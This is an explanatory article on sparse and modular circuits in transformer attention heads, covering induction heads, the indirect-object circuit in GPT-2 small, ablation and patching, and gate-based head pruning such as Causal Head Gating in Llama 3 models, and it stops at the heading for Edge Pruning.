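# Sparse and modular circuits in transformer attention heads

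## How an attention head computes, and what sparse and modular mean

A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama is a transformer, a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The network keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately, and attention heads, which are the only parts of the network that move information between positions. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use in experiments, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

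Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks, want to explain what each head does. This is hard in most trained models because most heads are polysemantic (they do several unrelated jobs on different inputs) and spread their attention over many positions. Some methods search a trained model for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. Others change the training so that the model has fewer active parts. With both approaches, researchers hope to get heads that perform separate, nameable operations without changing how the model behaves.

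### One head, step by step

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds its result back. This vector at position $i$ is written $x_i$ and has 768 entries in GPT-2 small. A head at position $i$ then does the following.

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and multiplies the vector at each visible position $j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. Queries and keys are short, 64 entries each in GPT-2 small.
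2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the key length: $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. This is the score.
3. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}$. The sum runs over position $i$ and everything before it. A mask hides later positions.
4. It computes a value at each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and mixes the values according to the weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
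5. It multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds the result, $W_O r_i$, to the residual stream at position $i$.

All heads in a layer run in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs. Elhage and colleagues stress this because textbooks usually present the heads as one concatenated block, which hides the fact that each head contributes a separate term. Switching off one head therefore subtracts only that head's term from the stream, although later layers then receive a different input, so their outputs may change too.

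The four matrices affect the head's computation only through two products. Substituting the first step into the second gives $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, so the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The head's output is $\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$, so the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes wherever it attends. (The word "circuit" has two senses, and here it means a product of matrices within one head.) To justify treating the two separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model without MLPs twice. The first run records every head's attention weights, and the second holds them fixed, which makes the output a linear function of the input tokens.

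The split between the QK and OV circuits also limits what a head can express. Elhage and colleagues found one-layer models in which a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", its OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and no part of the head links all three words.

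### Why softmax leaves no exact zeros

Suppose a head computes scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three positions. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the positions with a score of zero still receive some attention. Raising the first score to 10 reduces the other two weights to about 0.00005 each. An exponential is positive for every finite score, so only the mask on later positions makes weights exactly zero.

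Small attention weights add up in long texts. If one position has a score of 2 and 999 others have a score of 0, the highest-scoring position gets under 1% of the attention. A head can therefore score one position well above the rest and still put nearly all its weight on the others.

A large attention weight does not show that the head moved any information. Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads with nothing to match often attend to a default position, such as the first token, where the value vector is small. They therefore plotted each attention weight multiplied by the length of the corresponding value vector.

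### A score as a sum over pairs of features

The score formula is bilinear: linear in the query position's vector and linear in the key position's vector. Suppose each vector is a sum of features, directions that each stand for one property of the input, so that $x_i = \sum_a \alpha_a f_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b \beta_b g_b$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the strengths. Then, with the square root folded into $W_{QK}$,

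$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b \alpha_a \beta_b \, (f_a^\top W_{QK}\, g_b).$$

The head pairs every query feature with every key feature once. In an example with invented numbers, a head finds the recipient of a drink. The query position carries "a recipient comes next" with strength 2 and "past tense" with strength 1. The key position carries "person's name" with strength 3 and "near the start of the sentence" with strength 1.

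| Query feature | Key feature | $f^\top W_{QK}\, g$ | Contribution to the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| recipient next (2) | person's name (3) | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| recipient next (2) | near the start (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| past tense (1) | person's name (3) | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| past tense (1) | near the start (1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A single feature pair supplies 6.0 of the total score of 6.1, so "attends from recipient slots to names" would be a fair description of the head at this position. Real vectors have many more features. With 50 active on each side there are 2,500 terms, and one has to measure whether a few of them dominate. Even a large term has no effect on where the head attends if its value is the same at every key position, because it then cancels in the softmax.

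Finding the features is the harder problem. One could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so its individual coordinates have no special meaning. Features would be even harder to find under superposition, a common hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. This is possible because a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but for far more nearly perpendicular ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as unproven for large models. Superposition predicts units that respond to several unrelated things, but the survey notes that such units can also arise when there is room for every feature.

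### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Two kinds of attention head appear often in circuit experiments. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the earlier token's identity into the residual stream at the current position. An induction head uses that information to continue repeated sequences.

An induction head acts when the current token is A and "A B" occurred earlier in the text. A previous-token head in an early layer has already written at B that the previous token was A. The induction head's query at the second A matches this information, so the head attends to B, and its OV circuit raises the probability of B. One feature pair dominates the attention score, with "current token is A" on the query side and "previous token was A" on the key side. This works for any A and B, so given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head promotes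 "sat".

This mechanism needs at least two layers, because B's position contains nothing that matches the second A until a head in an earlier layer copies information about the first A there. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal version with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs, trained on synthetic item–label pairs.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raise that token's probability. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) measures the attention part with a score between 0 and 1, which is the share of a head's attention that goes to the right position, averaged over 1,000 random sequences.

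Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with more than 50,000 head removals. In small models, removing induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. For large models, they had mostly correlations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence, but only for a task on synthetic sequences. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did badly but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of other heads made little difference.

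### The indirect-object task

The sentence "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Alice". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built a dataset of such sentences from 15 templates and looked for the heads in GPT-2 small that solve the task. They mainly measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, before the final softmax. Over 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on its own prompts for this task. This is probably lower because Wang and colleagues only compared the scores of the two names.

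The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and attend back to the first. Induction heads get the same information another way, using the output of previous-token heads. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read the signal that John is a repeat and write it into the queries of the name-mover heads. The name movers then attend to "Alice" rather than either "John", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy her name to the output. Two negative name movers make her name less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The last class, backup name movers, does little unless the regular name movers are removed.

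Wang and colleagues' account covers attention but leaves out the MLPs. This omission matters because the model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is knocked out.

### Removing a head, and swapping its output

To learn what a head contributes, researchers replace its output and watch what changes. They call this ablation when the aim is to remove the head's contribution. The result depends heavily on the replacement they choose.

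Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a constant. Suppose a head's output along some direction averages 4 over many prompts and is 5 on the current one. Zero ablation removes all 5, including the 4 that later layers receive on average. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which removes only the 1 that is specific to this prompt. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation.

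The average output depends on which prompts are averaged. If every prompt repeats a name, the average still encodes that some name repeats, which is part of the information needed for the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template to keep the grammar constant.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt, drawn from a suitable set. This avoids a problem with averaging, since the average of many outputs may be a vector the model never produces. But the replacement brings in details of the other prompt, so one has to repeat the test over many draws.

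Activation patching is the same operation with a chosen partner prompt. Researchers run the model on the Alice sentence and on a variant that swaps the names' roles, then copy one head's output from one run into the other. If the logit difference is 3 on the first and −3 on the second, and a patch into the second run raises it to 0, the patch recovers half of the difference between the two runs. Barez and colleagues warn that this ratio can fall below zero or exceed one, and that it is unstable when the two runs hardly differ. Path patching changes only what a head sends along one route, such as into the queries of the name movers. Wang and colleagues used it to trace their circuit backwards from the output.

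### Sufficient, necessary, faithful, modular

A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it performs the task with everything outside it ablated, and necessary if the model fails at the task without it. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit was fairly close to sufficient, keeping 87% of the full model's logit difference.

If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either can produce the answer, each circuit is sufficient but not necessary. GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like this. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. So a small drop after an ablation does not prove that the ablated head contributed nothing in the ordinary run.

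People use "faithful" in several ways. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if its score is close to the full model's, while Barez and colleagues say the term usually means both sufficient and necessary. A stricter sense is better for judging what a head computes, in which an explanation is faithful only if it describes the computation the model performs, not just its output. Matching outputs is weak evidence of that. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, and it matched the model's score about as well as their full circuit did, but knocking out parts of both the circuit and the model showed that it was incomplete. Their full circuit passed random knockout tests, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's and model's scores differ by up to 3.09, which is most of the model's original score of 3.56.

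A head is modular if one can describe its function and remove or keep it independently of the other heads. The name movers have a clear function, but they can't be removed independently because removing them changes what the backup heads do. The output of the induction heads in this circuit mostly serves to point to the position of the first "John" rather than to predict the next token, so a label based on a head's behavior in one task may not describe what it does in another.

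### Four things that can be sparse

"Sparse" means that most items in some collection are zero or absent, and the collection varies between experiments. It may be heads, in which case the model uses only a few of GPT-2 small's 144. It may be attention edges, where an edge is one query position reading from one key position in one head. The 14-token Alice sentence has 105 edges per head and 15,120 across all heads. The collection may also be weights, of which a single head has nearly 200,000 in its four matrices, or the feature pairs that make up a score.

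None of these properties guarantees the others. If every query and key weight in a head is zero, those weights are as sparse as possible, but all the scores are equal, so the softmax spreads attention evenly over every visible position. Conversely, a head with dense weight matrices can put nearly all its attention on one token.

To make a model sparse, trainers add a penalty to the training loss. An L0 penalty counts the non-zero values, and an L1 penalty sums their absolute values. Weights of 3 and 0.1 each add 1 to the L0 penalty, but they add 3 and 0.1 to the L1 penalty. L1 therefore keeps shrinking the large weight after the small one has reached zero. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, prefer L0 because it does not shrink the remaining weights. A network can also reduce an L1 penalty on activations without removing any,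 by halving an activation and doubling the weights that read it. An unmodified L1 penalty is useless on attention weights because they are positive and sum to one, which makes the penalty the same for every attention pattern.

### Training an on/off gate

L0 has its own difficulty because a count cannot be trained directly. Suppose each head's output is multiplied by a gate $z$, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. With 144 heads, there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ settings, too many to try. Gradient descent uses the change in loss when a parameter moves slightly, but a hard switch is flat everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined.

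Louizos and colleagues make the gates random. If gate $j$ is on with probability $\pi_j$, the expected number of open gates is $\sum_j \pi_j$, which is smooth and easy to penalise. The effect of the gates on the model's predictions still passes through a hard 0 or 1, so they replace the coin flip with a continuous approximation, the binary concrete distribution (the two-way case of what many papers call the Gumbel-softmax). Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

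$$s = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right).$$

All the randomness is in $u$, so gradients flow to the trainable parameter $\log\alpha$, which controls how likely the gate is to be open. A low temperature $\beta$ pushes samples towards 0 or 1, but they never reach either, and a gate at 0.01 does not fully remove what it controls. The hard concrete distribution therefore stretches $s$ to run from, say, −0.1 to 1.1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1. With $\log\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a draw of $u = 0.9$ gives $s \approx 0.99$, which stretches to 1.09 and clips to exactly 1. A draw of 0.1 clips to exactly 0, and a draw of 0.7 gives a gate of 0.91, which is not clipped, so gradients can pass through it. The probability that a gate is non-zero has a simple formula, which is used as the L0 penalty. Sharing one gate among a group of weights, such as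 a head, switches the whole group on or off together.

The straight-through estimator is cruder. It uses the hard 0 or 1 when running the model forwards, but computes gradients as if the threshold's output were equal to its input. Bengio and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They say that the estimator is biased, and that its gradient has the right sign for a single layer of gates but is not guaranteed to have it through several. Louizos and colleagues object to the estimator because of this bias. It still works in practice, and it was the best of the simple options in the experiments of *Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2016).

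Either method can be used to search for circuits in a trained model. The original weights stay frozen while gradient descent closes every gate it can without ruining the model's performance on the task. Barez and colleagues report that such searches usually find smaller circuits than patching components one at a time, but that the result can vary with chance and with settings such as the learning rate. Two runs on the same model may return different sets of heads.

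## Gates on whole heads in Llama 3 models

Louizos and colleagues used their gates to prune individual weights. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, instead put one gate on each of the 48 heads in a translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence. They continued training the encoder with an L0 penalty on the gates and kept the decoder, which writes the translation, frozen. With 10 heads left, the model stayed within 0.15 points of its original BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations. On film subtitles, which are easier to translate, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points. The last heads to be pruned were mostly ones with recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or from a verb to its subject. But the encoder's weights could change during pruning, so the remaining heads may have taken on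 functions of the pruned ones.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. In BERT, an early language model, this never lowered accuracy by more than 0.96% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A translation model lost under 3 BLEU points in every layer except the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder, where it lost 18.89. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, let the user fix the number of heads in advance and learned which ones to keep. With an L0 penalty, the user instead has to adjust the penalty's strength and see how many heads remain.

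A gate can also be a permanent part of the model. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models with gates on the attention output, setting each gate's value according to the current token. They attribute the improvement to the non-linear step that the gate adds between the value and output matrices, which otherwise merge into one linear map, and to most gate values being close to zero. Their gated models also stopped sending large amounts of attention to the first tokens of a text, probably because a head with nothing to match can now close its gate. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports a related effect in a simplified mathematical model, where standard softmax forces heads that miss the relevant token to attend to irrelevant ones. With variants of softmax that weaken this effect, the heads specialised, and the model needed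 about one head per hidden feature. Gates of this kind are trained together with the model and change from token to token, so they don't show which heads an existing model needs for a particular task.

### One gate per head, fitted twice

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fit gates to existing language models and leave all the weights frozen. Each head gets one gate $G_{\ell,h}$ between 0 and 1, where $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ the head. The gate multiplies the head's mixture of values just before the output matrix, so the head adds $G_{\ell,h} W_O r_i$ to the residual stream instead of $W_O r_i$. It has the same value at every position and for every prompt in the dataset. The fit minimises

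$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h}).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting a target text $y$ after a prompt $x$. The method therefore does not need matched pairs of prompts like those Wang and colleagues built for the indirect-object task, and the target can be a mathematical solution several lines long.

The second term lowers the loss as gates open if $\lambda$ is positive, and as they close if $\lambda$ is negative. It uses the inverse of the sigmoid, $\sigma^{-1}(G) = \log\frac{G}{1-G}$, which is 0 for a gate at 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9, and about −2.2 at 0.1. Nam and colleagues clip this term so that the prediction loss remains the stronger influence.

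Without the push, an open gate would be ambiguous. The model may need the head, or the head may make no difference, in which case nothing moves its gate away from wherever it happens to be. Nam and colleagues separate these cases with three fits:

1. They fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, using only the prediction loss.
2. Starting from those gates, they fit again with $\lambda > 0$, which pushes gates towards 1. The result is $G^+$.
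3. Starting from the same gates as in step 2, they fit with $\lambda < 0$, which pushes gates towards 0. The result is $G^-$.

The shared starting point matters because two unrelated fits could produce different sets of heads by chance. Because each head has only one trainable number, the procedure takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

A head is *facilitating* if its gate stays open in both fits, *interfering* if it stays closed in both, and *irrelevant* if it goes whichever way the push sends it. Each class has a score between 0 and 1. Facilitation is $G^-$, interference is $1 - G^+$, and irrelevance is $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$. Three heads with invented gate values show how the scores work:

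| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The formula for irrelevance comes from the table of classes in *Causal Head Gating*. The paper's running text has $G^- \times (1 - G^+)$ instead, which must be a slip, because it would give head C a score of about 0.001. That product is large only for a head whose gate is open when pushed to close and closed when pushed to open. The documentation of the accompanying code package, PyPI's *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, also differs from the paper. Its table of classes swaps the gate patterns for interfering and irrelevant heads, and it reverses the signs of the push.

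### Two heads that can replace each other

Suppose heads P and Q both copy the correct answer into the residual stream, and either is enough on its own. The prediction loss is 0.1 if at least one of their gates is open and 3.0 if both are closed. For simplicity, let the push subtract 0.5 from the loss for each open gate in the fit for $G^+$ and add 0.5 for each open gate in the fit for $G^-$.

| Open heads | Prediction loss | Total in the $G^+$ fit | Total in the $G^-$ fit |
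| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P and Q | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| P only | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Q only | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| neither | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The $G^+$ fit opens both gates. The $G^-$ fit closes one of them, but closing either works equally well, so the outcome depends on the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. If P stays open, P counts as facilitating and Q as irrelevant. Another seed may reverse the labels for the same model and task. If each outcome is equally likely, the chance that the same head stays open across ten seeds is 1 in 512.

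As with any two parallel circuits, neither head is necessary until the other is closed. So it's risky to call the heads that survive the $G^-$ fit necessary for the task, as *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) does when it applies the same method to overconfident errors. Nam and colleagues are slightly more careful and call such heads "likely necessary".

### Which heads matter for which task

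Nam and colleagues used four Llama 3 models: three with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and an instruction-tuned version of the 3-billion-parameter model (one trained further to follow instructions). They tested syntax questions from the BIG-Bench collection, multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, and mathematics problems with worked solutions from OpenMathInstruct-2. They fitted the gates with ten random seeds for each combination of model and task.

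To check the labels, they ranked the heads by each score and went through the top 50 in order. Starting from the gates in $G^+$, they compared the log-probability of the target text with each head switched on and off. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, switching off irrelevant heads left it almost unchanged, and switching off interfering heads raised it until no interfering heads remained. The result for facilitating heads is the most informative, because their scores come from $G^-$, yet performance still fell in $G^+$, where most of the heads that could replace them are open. The result for interfering heads is closer to a repeat of the fit, which had already closed those gates in $G^+$ because closing them improved the same log-probability.

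For syntax, 25.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 and 63.0% had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5. The figures for common sense were similar, at 27.4% and 64.6%. In mathematics, 52.6% of heads were facilitating and 39.0% were irrelevant. Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics needs more heads because it is more complex and takes several steps. A worked solution also requires the model to read English, reason, and write formulas in LaTeX, and one set of gates has to cover all three.

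Part of the difference may come from the loss function. As printed, the first term sums the log-probabilities of all target tokens, so a long solution produces a much larger loss than a short answer. The same $\lambda$ then pushes relatively less to close heads, and more stay open. The difference in scale is visible in the plots of the ablation check, where the axis for the change in log-probability runs down to −150 for mathematics but only to −3 for the other two tasks. To know how many extra heads mathematics needs, one would have to compare targets of equal length or scale $\lambda$ to match.

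The proportions were very similar in all four models. Nam and colleagues report correlations between models of at least 94.92%, with an average of 99.2%. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear. Only the two 3-billion-parameter models share an architecture. The others have different numbers of heads, which can't be matched one to one, so the correlations presumably compare the overall distributions of scores. If those are cumulative distributions, as in the paper's plots, they all rise from left to right, so any two will correlate strongly even when they differ quite a lot.

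### How much the labels change between seeds

The results are similar across models but differ greatly between runs on the same model. The table shows the percentage of all heads that Nam and colleagues found to be facilitating in all ten seeds, and the percentage that were facilitating in at least one.

| Task | Seeds | 1B | 3B | 3B, instruction-tuned | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
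| Syntax | all ten | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Syntax | at least one | 72.1 | 67.9 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| Common sense | all ten | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 18.7 |
| Common sense | at least one | 56.6 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 60.3 |
| Mathematics | all ten | 38.3 | 24.6 | 18.3 | 25.3 |
| Mathematics | at least one | 81.1 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |

The instruction-tuned model has 672 heads. Every fit for syntax kept the same set of about five heads (0.7%), and every fit for mathematics kept the same set of about 120. Interfering heads were even less stable. At most 1.3% of heads were interfering in all ten seeds, but between 13.8% and 59.2% were interfering in at least one. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one seed.

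Some of this spread is expected from counting over ten runs. If each run for syntax picked 25.6% of the heads at random, about 95% of heads would be facilitating at least once, and about one in a million would be facilitating every time. The actual figures are around 70% and 1%, so the fits overlap more than chance would predict, with some heads almost always kept and many never kept. For mathematics, random choice would give 99.9% and 0.16%. The actual figures for mathematics are further from chance, with at least 18% of heads kept in every run.

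Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sparse circuits with little overlap, each sufficient for the task. In the abstract of *Causal Head Gating*, they describe the heads as having "low modularity" because the role of each head depends on the others. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites their experiments as evidence that the effects of heads depend on context. It also offers a reason why models can have specialised heads and still work after pruning. Spreading a fixed total key size over several heads reduces interference between the relations they detect, until the heads become too small.

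The example of P and Q shows that a head's label can be unstable even when its function stays the same. Both heads copy the answer in every run, and only the need for them varies. Like the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, they can't be removed independently, but a single sentence could describe what each one does across all seeds.

The table contains some evidence of a stronger kind of dependence. In the 1-billion-parameter model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one seed and 57.2% were interfering in at least one. These add up to 129.3%, so at least 29.3% of heads were in both groups. The same calculation gives minimums of 19% to 29% for the other three models. Simple redundancy of the P-and-Q kind can't explain this overlap, because it makes a head unnecessary but never harmful.

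A head's label might flip between facilitating and interfering even if its computation stays the same. For example, the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the name that other heads copy. A head like that could improve predictions when the copying heads are too strong and damage them when most of those heads are off.

Another possible explanation is that some fits stopped too early. Prediction loss alone does not determine the gate of an irrelevant head, so its value at the end of the first stage is arbitrary. If the push in the second stage is too weak or too short to move the gate, it will stay low in both $G^+$ and $G^-$, making the head look interfering, or high in both, making it look facilitating. Running the second stage for longer would test this by showing whether fewer heads switch between the two labels.

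### Comparison with activation patching

Nam and colleagues also compared their gates with causal mediation analysis, which here means activation patching between prompts that differ in one controlled respect. They expected most heads found by patching to be useful, but they expected patching to miss many other useful heads. They expected gates to find more heads with less precision. If so, the heads that patching finds should have high facilitation scores, but patching would miss many other heads with high scores.

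One comparison used six simple word tasks, including finding antonyms, translating English to French, and forming plurals. Each prompt gave ten worked examples followed by a new word. The researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, which removed the information about the task, and then restored one head's output from the original run. If this brought back the correct answer, the head probably carried information about the task. They counted a head if its effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean.

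The other comparison used patterns such as "flow, Started, flow" (ABA) and "flow, Started, Started" (ABB). Earlier patching experiments had divided the heads involved into three types. Symbol-abstraction heads represent a word by its place in the pattern (A or B), symbolic-induction heads predict the next symbol, and retrieval heads turn that symbol back into a word.

Since a useful head may look irrelevant in any single fit, Nam and colleagues fitted gates 10 times for each word task and 20 times for the patterns, and took each head's highest facilitation score. In both comparisons, the heads that patching identified scored much higher than the rest ($t = 8.52$ for the word tasks and $t = 11.18$ for the patterns, with $p$ below $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-15}$). This is good evidence that gating finds most of the heads that patching finds. It doesn't show how many of the heads found only by gating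 are useful, and taking the maximum over 10 or 20 runs makes it easier for any head to get a high score.

### Separating instructions from examples

An ordinary fit can't distinguish between the parts of a task. To answer an antonym prompt with ten examples, a model has to infer from the examples that it should give antonyms, and then find the antonym of the new word. Heads that do either job will be classified as facilitating.

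Nam and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of each word task, with an instruction such as "generate the word with opposite meaning" and a single example. The second half of the job is the same in both versions. They then looked for one set of gates that keeps performance on one version and destroys it on the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(G) = \mathcal{L}(G; D_R, \lambda) - \mathcal{L}(G; D_F, \lambda), \qquad \lambda < 0.$$

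$D_R$ is the dataset to retain and $D_F$ is the dataset to forget. Because of the minus sign, the fit improves when predictions on $D_F$ get worse. The gates were fitted on five of the six word tasks and tested on the sixth, so a good result on the sixth would mean the gates had isolated something about instructions or examples in general. All these experiments used the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model.

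The fits were very effective at destroying the version to forget. Accuracy on the sixth task fell to zero when the gates had been fitted to forget examples, and it also collapsed on instructions when those were the target. How much survived on the other version depended on the task. For forming plurals, the results were:

| Version to retain | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with instructions |
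| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | 98% → 92% | 98% → 0% |
| Instructions | 98% → 0% | 98% → 21% |

The first row shows a clean separation. With the chosen gates closed, the model failed completely when it had to follow an instruction but could still form plurals when it saw ten examples. The separation in the second row is not clean, because accuracy on the version that the fit was supposed to protect dropped by 77 percentage points. Nam and colleagues describe this as a more modest drop than the fall to zero. Some of the heads that the model needs to learn from examples also seem to be important for following the instruction or for producing the plural itself.

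Nam and colleagues counted performance with instructions as robust for three of the six tasks (capital cities, English to French, and past tense) and performance with examples as robust for four (capital letters, English to French, past tense, and plurals). Only English to French and past tense are on both lists, and antonyms are on neither. The claim that the two abilities use separable heads therefore has clear support in both directions for two of the six tasks. Researchers using Edge Pruning, which masks individual connections instead of whole heads, found substantial overlap between the mechanisms for instructions and examples in a different model.

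There is also a problem with the equation. The push on the gates depends only on $G$ and $\lambda$, which are the same in both terms, so it cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(G) = -\sum_{D_R} \log P(y \mid x; G) + \sum_{D_F} \log P(y \mid x; G).$$

The value of $\lambda$ then has no effect, although Nam and colleagues specify that it should be negative, presumably to close gates that neither version needs. The actual code may add the push once, after the subtraction. The PyPI documentation describes the three ordinary fits but not the contrastive one, so it doesn't show whether the code does this.

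The accuracy figures hold either way, since they come from running the model with the fitted gates. But the interpretation of the gates depends on whether the push cancels. If it does, a head that matters for neither version can end up with an open or a closed gate, so the set of open heads isn't a minimal circuit for the retained version.

Another problem is that fitting the gates rewards any change that makes the unwanted answers less likely. It could close the heads that infer a task from examples, as intended, but it could also close heads that recognise the layout of the prompt, or leave open a combination of heads that disrupts the answer. Any of the three could produce zero accuracy. Patching the closed heads back in one at a time and checking which information returns could distinguish them.

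### What a gate leaves out

A gate at zero is a zero ablation, so a head can count as facilitating merely because later layers rely on its average output. Replacing $G W_O r_i$ with a blend of the head's output and its average would avoid this, but it requires choosing which prompts to average over.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses masks to choose heads whose outputs are swapped between ordinary runs and runs with an injected signal, rather than set to zero. Each mask selects a fixed number of heads. Swapping between 2.8% and 4.2% of the heads, depending on the model, changed whether the model reported a position for the signal. The researchers selected one set of heads to switch the reports on and a separate set to switch them off. They selected the heads using one kind of answer label and then used the same heads for six kinds, which helps check that a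 mask hasn't simply adapted to the details of a prompt.

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies which heads matter but not why, or what they compute. They recommend fitting the gates several times and using the results alongside methods that test a specific hypothesis, such as patching. Each head also has only one gate, so if a polysemantic head does one useful job and one harmful job within the same dataset, the gate can only reflect their net effect.

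Induction, symbol-abstraction and retrieval heads can all have a gate close to 1, so telling them apart requires looking at where a head attends and what it writes. Nam and colleagues found all three types among the heads with high facilitation scores when they compared their gates with patching on ABA and ABB patterns. The gates alone therefore don't justify a comment in the code package's ABA example, which describes the heads that survive the $G^-$ fit as "likely induction heads".

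## Masks on connections, and whether circuits can be separated and combined

Closing the gate on a head removes its output to every later component, which is often too coarse. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads matter because of what they write into the queries of the name movers, and their other effects may be irrelevant to the task. To isolate a specific connection like this, researchers can keep every component and put a mask on each connection between components.

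Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learn masks for all of a model's connections at once. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. Each term in that sum is one connection. A head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so an earlier component has three connections to it. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections. The paper calls these connections edges, but they differ from attention edges, which link two positions within one head. A mask on a connection has the same value at every position.

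### How Edge Pruning works

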